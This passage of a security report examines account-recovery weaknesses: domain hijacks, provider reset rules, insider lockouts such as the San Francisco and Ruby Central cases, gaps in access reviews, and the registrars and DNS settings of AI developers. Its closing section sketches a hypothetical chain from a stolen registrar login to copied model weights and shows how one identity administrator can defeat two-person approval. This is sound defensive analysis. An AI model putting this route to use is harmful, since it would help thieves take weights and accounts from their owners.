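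The AWS and GitHub documents show that control of a domain isn't enough by itself to defeat a hardware key. At AWS, a thief who controls the domain can reset the password but then also needs the registered phone. At GitHub, the thief can't set a new password without either the second factor or both staff approval and a credential or known device.

It is less certain whether Google still requires the second factor after a reset. Its instructions for the CNAME reset end with a new password and a normal sign-in and do not mention removing a second factor. This suggests that the second factor is still required, unlike in 2012, when recovery through a secondary address switched it off. Google also stated in 2024 that users with two-step sign-in could reset a password only by recovery email, which prevents one phone number from supplying both the reset and the second factor. That rule appeared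 among the settings for ordinary users, so it may not cover super-administrators.

A thief who can promote an ordinary user to super-administrator doesn't need to get into an existing super-administrator's account. The new super-administrator signs in with their own password and second factor, and can then remove everyone else's. Hardware keys on all the ordinary accounts would prevent this, because the thief has to sign in to one of them first, but keys on only the existing super-administrators' accounts would not.

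An outside identity provider protects these accounts less than a company might expect. The AWS root user signs in to AWS directly, so a strict policy at Okta doesn't apply to it. Microsoft's emergency accounts bypass the outside provider by design. Google's *Set up password recovery for users* explains that the self-recovery setting for ordinary users and lesser administrators has no effect if the company signs in through another provider. It doesn't extend that exemption to super-administrators, who presumably keep a Google password that somebody could reset. A super-administrator can also change or delete the connection to the outside provider.

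### Companies locked out for days

Providers keep these routes open because customers do lose access, sometimes with serious consequences. In the spring of 2026, a company reported in *URGENT*, a post on AWS's support forum, that its production website had been down for more than ten days. A former developer held the root user's second factor and wasn't answering. The company could read the root mailbox and had reset the password, but it couldn't sign in without the second factor. It had sent AWS bank statements showing its payments, an authorisation on company letterhead and proof of access to the mailbox. Its latest request had been waiting for over 20 hours.

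Another user pointed out that the lock-out had not caused the outage. But nobody left at the company had the access needed to repair the site.

That summer a thief stole an AWS customer's phone, leaving the customer without the second factor or the registered number. The account was also suspended for an unpaid bill, which the owner couldn't pay without signing in. The owner reported in *Locked out of root account (lost MFA + stolen phone)* that AWS asked for a notarised affidavit and copies of a government identity card, approved removing the second factor, and then waited another 24 hours before removing it. The process took several days. AWS support staff can evidently remove a second factor, which qualifies the company's assurance that they can't modify credentials "under any circumstances".

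Microsoft customers describe similar problems. Hans (2026) reported that every administrator in an organisation had used the same authenticator app and lost it when changing devices, with no other method on file. Hoàng (2026), in *Urgent*, was the only Global Administrator of a tenant and no longer had the phone with the authenticator app. Microsoft's telephone support sent him to a contact page that he couldn't use. An Okta user, vrdnn, asked for help after their company's super-administrator had left. The account manager's email address no longer existed, and vrdnn could open only a trial account, which didn't allow support cases.

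People post on forums when the normal process has failed them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often lock-outs happen or how long they typically last. Microsoft puts demand for account recovery at about 1% to 3% of users a month, but that figure covers all employees, most of whom have an administrator who can help them. No provider seems to publish a count of top administrators who were locked out, or of impostors who used recovery to take over such an account.

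Another argument for generous recovery is that the person locked out may be the victim of a takeover. An intruder who gets into an administrator account can delete the owner's keys, and the owner then needs a way back in that doesn't depend on anything inside the account. AWS gives this emergency as a reason to keep the root user's recovery channels in order. A company that still controls its domain can quickly prove that it does, and the intruder can't easily block that proof.

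### The same evidence from owner and thief

The company in *URGENT* could show AWS that it controlled the root mailbox, but so could anyone who had stolen its domain. If AWS had accepted control of the mailbox as sufficient proof, either would have gained access to the account within minutes. The company's bank statements distinguished it from a thief, but a person had to examine them, which caused the long delay.

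The attacker at Fox-IT controlled the company's DNS for nearly seven hours and diverted its mail for ten minutes. Under the current rules, ten minutes of diverted mail would be enough to reset an AWS root password but not to remove the second factor, and seven hours of DNS control would be more than enough for Google's CNAME reset. The thieves who took NiceHash's domain in 2020 tried password resets at GitHub. Under GitHub's current rules, the emailed link alone would not let them reset the password on any account with a second factor.

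Waiting periods look like the easiest improvement. Fox-IT, Steakhouse and eth.limo all had their DNS records back in under thirteen hours. If a provider had accepted proof of domain control but checked the DNS record again 24 hours later before acting, it would have found that all three owners had removed the thief's record. Panix took about 40 hours, so it would have needed a two-day wait. The second check works even if the thief has intercepted every warning.

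A day's delay does little harm to a company that has already been locked out for ten days, but much more to an owner who is trying to evict an intruder. Providers could reasonably shorten the wait when control of an account has just changed. AWS currently imposes a 24-hour wait after it has seen a notarised affidavit, but states no wait after an email and a phone call. If the aim is to delay the people with the weakest evidence, the longer wait should follow the email and phone call.

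Most of the lock-outs involved a single administrator or a single kind of device, so adding another would also have been a simpler remedy than making recovery easier. AWS allows eight second-factor devices per root user, Microsoft advises two emergency accounts, and GitHub's *Maintaining ownership continuity for your organization* recommends at least two owners. A company that follows this advice will seldom need to prove anything to a support agent and could do without the weaker recovery routes.

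Small firms often won't follow it, and a provider has to write rules for them too. It could let careful customers opt out, as AWS does with the email-and-phone fallback. Google lets a company turn off self-recovery, but it publishes no way for the company to stop the support desk from accepting proof of domain control, or to prevent an ordinary user from being promoted to administrator.

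## Employees who held the only administrator account, and what access reviews cover

The company in *URGENT* could not log in as its AWS root user because a former developer still held the second factor. Nobody had stolen a domain or deceived a support agent. A city government, a college and several small firms have been locked out in the same way, and court records show how each came to depend on one person. Many companies periodically review who has access to their systems, but those reviews would have missed most of these cases.

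### San Francisco's network, 2008

Terry Childs was the principal network engineer in San Francisco's technology department. From 2005 he built FiberWAN, a fibre-optic network that carried email, databases and internet access for city departments. *P. v. Childs* (California Court of Appeal, 2013) describes how he became the only person who could administer it. At first all the network engineers could see its configurations, and at least one colleague, Glacier Ybanez, had the password. When Ybanez returned from another assignment in the spring of 2007, the passwords had changed and Childs refused to give him the new ones.

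Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away. Tong saw the danger but feared that confronting Childs would make him work less, and hoped to move him to another project within six to nine months. When Childs took long leaves, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened each time to prove that he hadn't used them.

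Tong also counted on the network's version of account recovery, a feature of the Cisco equipment that lets someone with physical access to a device set a new password. Childs disabled the feature on the devices in city departments. He couldn't disable it on the core devices, so he kept their configurations only in memory that a restart would erase. Resetting a password required a restart, so anyone who tried it would have wiped the settings the network needed to work.

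On 9 July 2008 managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, and later gave them passwords that didn't work. Police arrested him on 12 July. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the correct passwords and a backup of the configurations to the mayor, Gavin Newsom.

The network kept running for those 12 days, but the city could not repair or change it. The city also postponed electrical work planned for 19 July, because losing power might have erased the configurations. It paid consultants $646,000, and its own staff spent time worth another $220,000. A jury convicted Childs of denying computer services to an authorised user. He received a four-year prison sentence and an order to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. The appeals court upheld both and rejected his argument that the law applied only to outside hackers.

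Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who weren't competent to run it. He had a point about the 9 July meeting, where managers asked for the passwords while other people listened on a speakerphone. Three experts testified that disclosing a password that way was unwise. But he had also lied about having access and applied to copyright the city's network configurations as his own work.

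The city owned the network, but no outside provider could restore access on proof of ownership. Cisco's specialists could not get in without risking the configurations. An access review would not have helped much either, because reviewers look for people who have more access than their job requires, and Childs's job required his. The problem was that nobody else had administrator access, and his manager had known that for more than a year.

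### A college locked out of Google, 2016

The American College of Education, an online college based in Indianapolis, used Google for its students' email. Triano Williams was its last remaining systems administrator. On 29 February 2016 the college put him on leave, changed his network password and disabled his account. In May, after students complained that they couldn't get into their email, the college discovered that it was locked out of its Google account and that Williams was still listed as the administrator, according to a federal judge's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Williams v. American College of Education et al.* (Feinerman, 2019).

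The college had cut off its administrator promptly from the network it ran itself, and had overlooked the account at Google. It asked Google for help, but Google would not give access to anyone except Williams, according to the college's version of events in Gizmodo's *For-Profit College Says Former Admin Demanded $200,000 to Reset School Password*. The college believed, from Google's records, that the account's recovery address was Williams's personal mailbox. In the notation of the toy example:

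College's Google account = Williams's password OR Williams's personal mailbox

Both routes to the administrator account depended on Williams, whom the college had just removed. Sophos News' *School sues sysadmin for wiping its only login to Gmail* (2017) quotes the college's complaint that Google could have reset the password if Williams had set up his administrator access through his work address.

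That complaint conflicts with the advice from Name.com and SEAL to keep recovery addresses off the company's own domain. A company can follow that advice without depending on one employee by using a mailbox outside its main domain that it controls and that at least two people can open. The company then has to keep track of and maintain one more mailbox.

Williams said the Google password was saved on the work laptop he had returned, and offered to help if the college sent the laptop back. The college said he had wiped it. His lawyer asked for $200,000 and a clean letter of reference. Williams described this as a settlement of his race discrimination claim, while the college treated it as a ransom. In September 2016 an Indiana court ordered him to pay $248,350 after he failed to appear.

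Feinerman later dismissed Williams's discrimination suit because he found that Williams had reinstalled the laptop's operating system in March 2016, destroying files, and had lied about it under oath. He did not decide whether Williams had deliberately locked the college out. A forensic examiner could not recover any saved Google login from the laptop, so it is unclear whether the password was ever saved there.

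Google had returned control by January 2017, up to eight months after the college noticed the problem. *College Lays Off Sys Admin and Loses Access to Google* (Schaffhauser, 2017) reports that the college had already moved to another provider by then. There is no public explanation of what evidence finally satisfied Google.

Under Google's current published rules, the college could have tried to recover its account by proving control of its domain with a DNS record, and might have regained access within days. The lockout kept 2,000 students from their email and coursework.

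### Registrar accounts in the hands of IT staff

Tavis Tso provided IT services to a company in Phoenix and had renewed its GoDaddy account in 2011. When the company wanted to update its contact details there in May 2015, Tso falsely said he no longer had the login. He then changed the contact details and set up his own Microsoft account to take over the company's domain, according to the plea agreement described in Sophos News' *"Admin from Hell" holds company to ransom with porn makeover* (2017).

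The company's employees lost their email, and its homepage went blank. Tso offered to restore everything for $10,000. When the company refused, he redirected the homepage to a pornographic site for several days. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona announced his sentence of four years' probation and $9,145 in restitution in *IT Contractor Convicted of Wire Fraud for Defacing Website of Arizona Company* (2017). The announcement doesn't include how the company proved to GoDaddy or Microsoft that it owned the domain.

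Casey Umetsu, who administered the network and domain of Finance Insurance in Honolulu, resigned on 16 August 2019. The next day he signed in from home to the company's account at Network Solutions, using the company's own user ID and password. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ex-IT exec gets probation for hijacking computer network* (2023) lists what he changed:

- the customer's name, to that of a different business
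- the contact email, to a Gmail address he controlled
- the phone number, to his own mobile
- the account password
- the DNS settings, which took down the company's website and email

Those changes replaced nearly everything the company might have used to recover the account. When an employee tried to regain control from a personal email address, Umetsu opened a dispute with the registrar, which locked everyone out until it was resolved. Freezing a disputed account is a sensible precaution and had helped after the theft of panix.com, but in Honolulu it helped keep the company out while its website and email were down.

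The attack lasted a week and cost the company between $95,000 and $150,000. Umetsu admitted that he wanted to persuade his former employer to rehire him at a higher salary, according to *Honolulu Man Pleads Guilty to Sabotaging Former Employer’s Computer Network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Hawaii). He offered to help find the culprit. In January 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, although prosecutors had asked for at least 30 months in prison.

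Tso and Umetsu took over accounts that belonged to somebody else, but in a 2026 dispute the two sides disagree about who owns the domain. System Two Security, a San Francisco startup, used detections.ai for its website and email. It says Andy Mog, its former field chief information security officer, registered the name on its behalf while he worked there. The company dismissed him in May 2026 and asked for the login. It alleges that he refused, reminded its chief executive that he liked to buy domains, and offered to sell the company the name at rising prices, according to Domain Name Wire's *Cybersecurity company says former employee is holding domain name hostage* (2026).

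Mog disputes the company's claims. He told the court that the registrant was another company, MillionMonkeys LLC, rather than himself or System Two, and supplied a screenshot of a GoDaddy account that listed MillionMonkeys as the registrant and him as the contact. He also said he did not intend to destroy the domain or transfer it maliciously while the court considered the case. The two sides agreed to leave things as they were while they pursued arbitration or another settlement, and detections.ai forwarded visitors to another of the company's domains.

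If System Two's version of events is right, it ran its email for some time on a domain name it had no documented right to. Its position is weaker than Tso's client's, which could at least point to an account it had been paying for. If System Two sent the registrar a recovery request, the registrar would find someone else's name on the record, and a careful support agent would refuse.

### A root password that nobody changed, 2025

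Ruby Central, a non-profit, operates RubyGems.org, from which programmers download software for the Ruby language. The service runs on AWS. Three people could open the password vault that held the root user's credentials: two members of staff and a longtime maintainer, André Arko. Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* gives the times in UTC:

- 18 September 2025, 18:04: Ruby Central tells Arko that it is ending his production access. Staff remove his personal AWS credentials but leave the root password unchanged.
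- 19 September, 04:34: Somebody signs in as the root user, changes the password a minute later, and then reduces the powers of authorised users.
- 30 September, 17:23: Arko emails Ruby Central to say that he still has access.
- 18:20: Staff discover that the root password in their vault no longer works.
- 18:24: They reset it, pass the second-factor check and regain control.

Ruby Central went more than eleven days without noticing that someone had changed its AWS root password, then recovered the account within four minutes of finding out. The reset worked because whoever changed the password had evidently left the root email address and second factor in place. Someone with root access could have changed those too, and Ruby Central would then have had to convince AWS support that it owned the account.

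Ruby Central attributes the sessions to an "unauthorized actor" and found no evidence of harm to users' data or the service. Arko (2025) published his email, in which he wrote that he had uninterrupted access through the root credentials from 18 to 30 September and was writing to disclose it.

Ruby Central and Arko also disagree about the vault. Ruby Central says it had correctly removed access to the shared credentials before the incident, but hadn't considered that somebody might have kept a copy. Arko wrote on 9 October that it had still not removed him from the account. Ruby Central's list of improvements gives his version some support, because it includes a promise to make sure that departing people lose access to the password manager. In either case, removing him from the vault would not have been enough. Anyone who has seen a shared password may still know it, so the organisation has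 to change it.

| Case | Whose name was on the account | What restored control | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | The city owned the equipment, but only Childs had the passwords | Childs gave them up | 12 days |
| American College of Education | Williams, as sole administrator | A decision by Google, on evidence that is not public | Up to eight months |
| Tso's client | The client, until Tso changed the contact details | Not public | At least several days |
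| Finance Insurance | The company, until Umetsu changed the details | Not public; a dispute had frozen the account | About a week |
| System Two Security | MillionMonkeys LLC, according to Mog | Nothing by June 2026 | Unresolved |
| Ruby Central | Ruby Central | A password reset and the second factor | Eleven days unnoticed, then four minutes |

The courts were much better at punishing people than at restoring access. Tso was sentenced two years after he took the domain, and Umetsu more than three. The college won its judgment against Williams in September 2016, but this did not restore access to its Google account, because Williams said he didn't know the password. San Francisco had help from police, prosecutors and Cisco's engineers, but still had to wait for Childs to give up the passwords.

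### How an access review is run

An access review is a periodic check of who holds which permissions and whether they still need them. A typical review runs as follows:

1. Somebody in IT or security exports a list of accounts and permissions, usually from the identity provider, and compares it with the personnel department's list of current staff.
2. Each manager or system owner receives the part of the list that concerns them.
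3. They mark each permission to keep, reduce or remove.
4. IT makes the changes and stores the completed list, and an auditor may later check a sample of it.

An access review works well for the accounts on its list. It catches the accountant who moved to sales and can still approve payments, or the contractor whose project ended in March. But a list exported from the identity provider covers only people who sign in through it, so it omits most recovery anchors.

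| Recovery anchor | Why the export may not show it | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar login | Staff often share one username and sign in at the registrar directly | The registrar's account page and invoices |
| Phone contract | It belongs to a carrier's billing account, or to an employee | The carrier's list of authorised users |
| Shared mailbox | It appears as a mailbox or group, without the people who can read it | The email system's membership and forwarding settings |
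| Recovery address or number | It is a field in a profile, while the export lists accounts and roles | The profile itself, at each provider |
| Cloud root user | It signs in to the cloud provider directly | The cloud provider's own credential report |

A company can add these items to a review, and some do. Registrars that support single sign-on will appear in the export. AWS produces a credential report that covers the root user, and Ruby Central used it on 30 September to find when the root password had changed. The same report, if checked on 20 September, would have shown the change.

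In these cases, each organisation would have drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate access list. The American College of Education could have exported its network accounts in March 2016 and confirmed that Williams's was disabled. Finance Insurance could have closed Umetsu's employee account on his last day, but the shared login at Network Solutions would still have worked the next morning. A review at Ruby Central that covered only personal AWS credentials would have recorded that staff had removed Arko's.

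### What the standards ask for

Companies usually run access reviews because a standard calls for them or a customer expects them. Customers most often request SOC 2, an auditor's report based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both are broad enough to cover a registrar login, but their requirements on access rights don't mention one, and the company defines which systems are in scope.

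NIST's *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, comes closer. One control requires organisations to change the credentials of shared accounts when somebody leaves the group that uses them, which Ruby Central failed to do. Another requires an organisation to keep access to the systems that a departing person controlled, which would have covered Childs, Williams and Umetsu. The catalogue's separate controls for DNS cover signed answers and reliable nameservers, while only the general rules on accounts cover who can sign in at the registrar.

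The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes *benchmarks*, which are lists of recommended settings for particular products. Its AWS benchmark recommends keeping the account's contact details current and making sure they reach more than one person, because AWS may need to contact the owner about suspicious activity. The same phone number can also help somebody get past a lost second factor, which is a better reason to check it. The CIS benchmark for Google Workspace recommends having more than one super-administrator and no more than four. Following that rule would have prevented the college's lock-out, provided the second administrator still worked there.

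CISA's baseline for Google Workspace addresses recovery most directly, requiring agencies to turn off self-recovery for super-administrators. Google has changed the default for this setting over the years.

| Document | What it asks for that bears on recovery | How often | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 criteria | Removal of credentials that people no longer need; guidance suggests periodic review | The company decides | Nobody by law, though contracts may require a report |
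| ISO 27001 | Review and removal of access rights, an inventory of assets, return of assets by leavers | The company's policy decides | Companies that choose certification |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Account reviews, new credentials for shared accounts, continued access after a departure | The organisation sets the interval | Federal agencies, and cloud firms that sell to them |
| CIS benchmark for AWS | Current contact details that reach several people, a second factor for the root user | No interval for contact details | Nobody |
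| CIS benchmark for Google Workspace | Two to four super-administrators | No interval | Nobody |
| CISA baseline for Google Workspace | Self-recovery switched off for super-administrators | A setting to maintain | Written for federal civilian agencies |
| NIST *Digital Identity Guidelines* | Rules for recovery codes sent by email, phone and post | At each recovery | Federal agencies' online services |
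| ICANN committee's guide for registrants | Careful choice of contact addresses at the registrar | Advice only | Nobody |

In December 2024 CISA issued a directive that made its baselines for cloud services compulsory, but at first the directive covered only the Microsoft 365 baselines, not the Google one. A company outside government can adopt the Google baseline voluntarily, and the setting costs nothing.

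NIST's recovery guidelines name more anchors than any other document in the table, but they are written for the service that runs the recovery rather than the customer whose account is at stake. An agency that follows them will send recovery codes properly to its website's users, but the guidelines don't cover checking whose mobile number is on the agency's own registrar account.

CISA's 2019 emergency directive, which covered registrar logins, was the clearest instruction to look for such accounts. But CISA issued it in response to a particular series of attacks, and it did not establish a regular review.

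Auditors for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test the systems a company has put in scope, so they don't test accounts the company has forgotten. Even Fox-IT, a security company, had neglected its registrar login for years. A standard can't list every kind of account, but a competent auditor who reads "access rights" broadly will ask about the registrar. The inventory that ISO 27001 requires should also include the company's domains, as some companies' inventories no doubt do.

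### Reviews that start from the account

A more reliable method is to start with the few accounts that control everything else. For each super-administrator and root user, the reviewer lists what can reset it, then what can reset each of those things, until reaching something that no one can reset. The result is a hand-drawn version of the account access graph from the first section. Most companies have few super-administrators and root users, so the graph would fit on a page or two. It would also help an attacker, so it needs to be stored carefully.

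Such a review would find items that no export contains, such as a departed employee's name on the list of people who may ask a registrar to lift a registry lock, or a registrar bill charged to a founder's credit card. It would also have to record the legal registrant of each domain. System Two's staff could apparently use detections.ai every day without anyone needing to know whose name it was registered in.

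What a company does when somebody leaves matters more than how often it reviews access. The root user's first disputed session began ten and a half hours after Arko learned that his access was ending, and Umetsu signed in to the registrar a day after he resigned. Ruby Central promised quarterly reviews of credentials after the incident, but a quarterly review would have found both problems, on average, about six weeks too late. Its promise to change "non-federated credentials" quickly after each departure is more useful. The identity provider doesn't manage these logins, so closing somebody's main account doesn't disable them.

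A company can't change a registrar password on an administrator's last day if that administrator is the only one who knows it, so a second person needs working access well before then. That person also has to use the access from time to time to check that it still works. On several occasions, Tong had an envelope that supposedly contained San Francisco's passwords, but he never opened it, so he never found out whether they worked.

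## Who controls recovery at AI developers

Anyone can look up which firms handle an AI developer's domain and mail, but not which employees can log in to those firms.

Silver's *Domain Registrars Used by Top AI Companies* lists the registrars of 28 companies' main domains. Ten used MarkMonitor, which specialises in corporate customers, and five used GoDaddy, whose employees fell for social engineering in 2020. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used OVH, where a support agent removed Steakhouse's second factor in 2026. The list is undated, so some companies may have changed registrars since.

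The table also shows lookup service results for six developers. "Not listed" means that the service left the item out, so the protection may still be in place.

| Domain | Registrar | Lock | DNSSEC | DNS host | Incoming mail | Date of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openai.com | MarkMonitor | Not listed | No | Microsoft Azure | Google | DNSSEC 10 June 2026; the rest undated |
| anthropic.com | MarkMonitor | Not listed | No | Cloudflare | Probably Google | DNSSEC and mail 10 June 2026; the rest undated |
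| x.ai (xAI) | MarkMonitor | Transfer lock | No | Cloudflare | Google | 12 July 2025; registrar undated |
| meta.com | RegistrarSafe, owned by Meta | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Proofpoint, a mail filter | Mail 24 November 2026; registrar undated |
| mistral.ai | Cloudflare | Not listed | Not listed | Cloudflare | Servers under mxrecord.io | 6 August 2026; registrar undated |
| deepseek.com | DNSPod | Not listed | No | Nameservers under dnsv4.com | NetEase | 2 August 2025; registrar undated |

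OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft all use MarkMonitor as their domain registrar, so a breach there could affect several competitors at once. A registrar with a few thousand corporate customers can probably check callers more carefully than one with millions of small ones. But Melbourne IT, another registrar, also had a good reputation before somebody used a reseller's stolen login to redirect nytimes.com.

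### Firms that can redirect or read the mail

OpenAI relies on three companies for its incoming mail, according to cside's *openai.com*. MarkMonitor can change the domain's nameservers, Microsoft runs them, and Google receives the messages. An employee who can edit DNS records in the Microsoft cloud account could therefore redirect password resets for accounts at Google. That access would look like an ordinary networking permission to someone reviewing the Microsoft account.

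OpenAI's self-recovery setting and second factors determine whether Google's DNS-record reset would be enough to take over an administrator account there, and these details aren't public.

Google's recovery rules matter to much of the industry. On 20 May 2026, DomainIntel (2026) surveyed 39 domains, most of them belonging to AI and other technology organisations, and found that 29 used Google Workspace for email and three used Microsoft 365. If a super-administrator at one of Google's competitors can't sign in, Google's support staff may have to decide whether the person asking for access is really the administrator.

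Cloudflare is both Mistral's registrar and its DNS host, so a single login may control both. Mistral's mail goes first to servers under mxrecord.io, according to Mewayz's *mistral.ai* (2026), although DNSGurus detected Google Workspace as the mail provider. These findings can both be right if a filtering service checks the messages and passes them on to Google. Meta has a similar arrangement with Proofpoint, according to DNSai's *Meta* (2026). Reset links pass through a mail filter too, so its administrators may be able to read them.

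Meta depends least on outside firms for its domains. It owns two registrars outright, RegistrarSEC and RegistrarSafe, which don't accept other customers. Whisper Canon's *meta.com* identifies the registrar only by number, but Statvoo's *WHOIS Lookup* gives a fuller record for facebook.com. That domain uses Meta's own nameservers, and both the registrar and the registry have locked it against transfers, changes and deletion.

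Meta's use of a subsidiary as the registrar for facebook.com removes the public support desk that an impostor might phone, but it also removes an outside check on Meta's own staff. If Verisign phones the registrar before lifting the domain's registry lock, it reaches an employee of that subsidiary.

### Locks, certificates and mail policies

Locks matter most against a thief who has the registrar login, but most of these lookups omit them. OffSeq Guard's *Is x.ai a Scam?* (2025) mentions x.ai's transfer lock, set by the registrar, as an example of good practice but doesn't give a full list of locks, so x.ai may also have had a registry lock. Anyone can check by looking up the domain's current registration record. ShowMyIP's *Domain WHOIS / RDAP Lookup* explains that RDAP, the successor to WHOIS, is now the authoritative source for generic endings such as .com.

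None of the four developers whose DNSSEC status is in the table used DNSSEC, and neither did facebook.com. This is a modest gap for account recovery, because DNSSEC rarely stops someone who has the registrar login.

The developers differ more on certificates. cside's copy of OpenAI's DNS includes CAA records that allow six issuers: Amazon, DigiCert, GoDaddy, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. None of the records specifies a customer account at the issuer, so an attacker who could pass a domain check might request a certificate from any of the six. IntoDNS.AI's *DNS & Email Security Report for anthropic.com* (2026) found no CAA records, so any issuer is allowed. xAI and DeepSeek also had none in the summer of 2025, according to OffSeq Guard's page on x.ai and its *Is deepseek.com a Scam?* (2025).

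The overall scores on such pages are a poor guide to this risk. IntoDNS.AI's *DNS & Email Security Report for openai.com* (2026) gives OpenAI 67 out of 100, while Anthropic gets 73, even though only OpenAI restricts who can issue its certificates. OpenAI lost marks because its website has no IPv6 address, which does not affect who can reset an account.

Four of the developers also lacked *MTA-STS*, a policy that lists which machines may receive a domain's email. A sending server that supports MTA-STS stores the policy for a set time and won't deliver to any machine not listed. This could keep a reset message from reaching a thief who has changed the MX record. A careful thief who controls the DNS could get a certificate and publish a new policy, so MTA-STS would mainly stop one who was careless or in a hurry.

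OpenAI and Anthropic publish strict *DMARC* policies, which instruct receiving servers to reject mail forged to look as if it comes from their domains. This makes it harder for an impostor to email a registrar from what looks like a company address. It doesn't affect who receives a password reset email, because that email isn't forged.

OpenAI's DNS also contains verification records for about 30 outside services, including Atlassian, Notion, Dropbox, Zoom and Stripe. Somebody probably added each record to prove control of openai.com to that service. Some may be for products OpenAI no longer uses, and a service that accepted the proof once won't necessarily accept it to reset an administrator's access. Still, the list is a useful starting point for an internal review because it may include accounts missing from the identity provider's export.

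### What a lookup can't show

The contact for facebook.com is "Domain Admin" at Meta. Listing a role is good practice because the contact stays valid when an employee leaves, but it doesn't show who reads the messages. A copy of *registrarsec.com* saved in 2024 lists the officers of Meta's registrars, who may never log in to the registrars' systems, but not the engineers who do.

Sometimes a domain's registration record doesn't name its owner. *Looks Like OpenAI Acquired GPT.com* infers OpenAI's purchase from the domain's redirect to ChatGPT, because the registration names only MarkMonitor's privacy service. *Anthropic Appears to Have Acquired Claude.com* describes the same service on Claude.com, which had moved to MarkMonitor from Network Solutions. Both inferences are reasonable, but a developer's own staff need firmer evidence of ownership, such as a purchase contract and a registrar account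 in the company's name. System Two was already using detections.ai when its dispute over the domain began.

Public records also don't show whether the registrar account has a second factor, which mailbox receives its password resets, who may lift a lock, or whether anyone reviews these arrangements. A developer could disclose some of this without helping an attacker much. For example, it could state that every nameserver change needs two people and that registrar accounts require hardware keys, and give the date when somebody last checked who had access.

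### The .ai registry and Google's own ending

xAI and Mistral use .ai for their main domains, and Anthropic uses claude.ai for its chatbot. DNSGurus lists MarkMonitor as the registrar for claude.ai and Cloudflare as its DNS host, the same firms that Anthropic uses for anthropic.com.

The government of Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, kept control of .ai when it hired the American company Identity Digital to run the technical side (UWI Five Islands, *Anguilla Strikes Digital Gold*, 2025). The two signed a five-year agreement in October 2024 (Anguilla Focus, *Anguilla’s .ai domain makes ‘milestone’ move to Identity Digital platform*). On 15 January 2025, Identity Digital moved more than 600,000 domains to its platform without downtime, and this was its 105th such migration, according to its executive Ram Mohan (*ai Soars*, 2025). By the end of that year, .ai had passed one million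 domains (Hogan Lovells, *AI reaches the 1 million mark*).

Identity Digital has far more experience than a small national registry is likely to have, and Anguilla has a strong reason to keep .ai trustworthy, because its government expected the domain to bring in 132 million East Caribbean dollars (about US$49 million) in 2025. Neither the experience nor the incentive proves that the registry would withstand an attack like those on .gh, .sl and .as in 2026. The agreement runs out in about 2029, and another change of operator would require another migration, which can be risky, as the move from Google Domains to Squarespace was.

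The move to Identity Digital made .ai domains easier to check. Their public records now follow ICANN's standard format and include creation and expiry dates, which were previously missing (Domain Name Wire, *Identity Digital is now managing .ai domains*, 2025). An owner who suspects that a forgotten domain is about to lapse can look up the expiry date.

The risk from the .ai registry differs between developers. xAI receives mail at x.ai, so somebody who compromised the registry could redirect its password resets. Anthropic has mail servers for anthropic.com. If its staff accounts use that domain, a compromise of .ai would mainly expose people who sign in to Claude, and the security of Verisign, which runs .com, would matter more for Anthropic's administrators.

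Google DeepMind's website is under .google, a top-level domain that Google runs through a subsidiary, Charleston Road Registry. Any53's *TLD SLA Compliance Metrics* lists that subsidiary as the operator. The application for .google, quoted by ICANNWiki, proposed to reserve the domain for Google alone and listed less dependence on outside infrastructure as one of the benefits. An impostor therefore can't take a .google name by deceiving an outside registry.

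Google's main domain is still google.com, which is registered through MarkMonitor. Mail to a google.com address depends on the .com registry, just as mail to openai.com does. Google also doesn't control the DNS root, which lists the nameservers for .google. Running .google protects the names under it from outside support staff, but it gives some Google employees more power over them.

### From a registrar login towards model weights

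A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards or permission. Control of the developer's domain name usually doesn't bring an attacker close to the weights, but a series of poor recovery settings could let the attacker use the domain to reach them.

Suppose a hypothetical developer keeps its mail with one provider, its employee logins with another and its weights in a cloud account:

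1. An attacker gets into the registrar account and takes control of the domain.
2. The mail provider accepts domain control as proof, so the attacker becomes an email super-administrator.
3. The attacker resets an administrator's account at the identity provider and reads the message in the administrator's mailbox.
4. As an identity administrator, the attacker gives an account permission to read the storage that holds the weights.
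5. The attacker copies the weights.

Every step has to work, and each has a control that would stop it.

| Step | What would stop the attacker | How that control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar login to domain | Registry lock | The registrar confirms an impostor's request |
| Domain to email administrator | Hardware keys on every account, and self-recovery off | The provider's support staff remove a key |
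| Email to identity administrator | A hardware key that a password reset leaves in place | The company's own help desk can remove it |
| Identity administrator to cloud permission | A separate identity system for the account with the weights | One employee administers both systems |
| Cloud permission to a copy of the weights | Approval by two people | One administrator can sign in as both of them |

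The thieves who took Liquid's domain in 2020 used its email to reach its document storage, so the early part of this chain is realistic. A developer with the controls in the table would be much harder to compromise. The attacker would also have to move a very large amount of data before anyone noticed.

The last row is easy to get wrong. Suppose the developer requires an engineer with the right permission and two approvers before anyone can copy the weights:

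Copy of the weights = engineer AND first approver AND second approver

If all three sign in through the same identity provider, its administrator can reset any of their accounts:

Engineer = own sign-in OR identity administrator

First approver = own sign-in OR identity administrator

Second approver = own sign-in OR identity administrator

If these lines are substituted into the first, the identity administrator alone is enough. The approval system would still record two approvals from two accounts, even though one person had made both.

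The remedy is to register the approvers' hardware keys in a system that the identity administrator can't change. That system needs an administrator too:

First approver = own key OR approval administrator

Second approver = own key OR approval administrator

The smallest group that can now copy the weights is two people, the identity administrator and the approval administrator. If a small team gives both jobs to one trusted engineer, that engineer can copy the weights alone, however many keys the developer has bought.

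Similarly, a separate identity system protects the weights from a stolen domain only if its administrators' recovery addresses are on a different domain. Otherwise, the thief can use a reset link to take over an administrator account there too. If the cloud account's root email address is on the main domain, a thief who also controls the registered phone number may be able to bypass both identity systems.

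### What an insider can do

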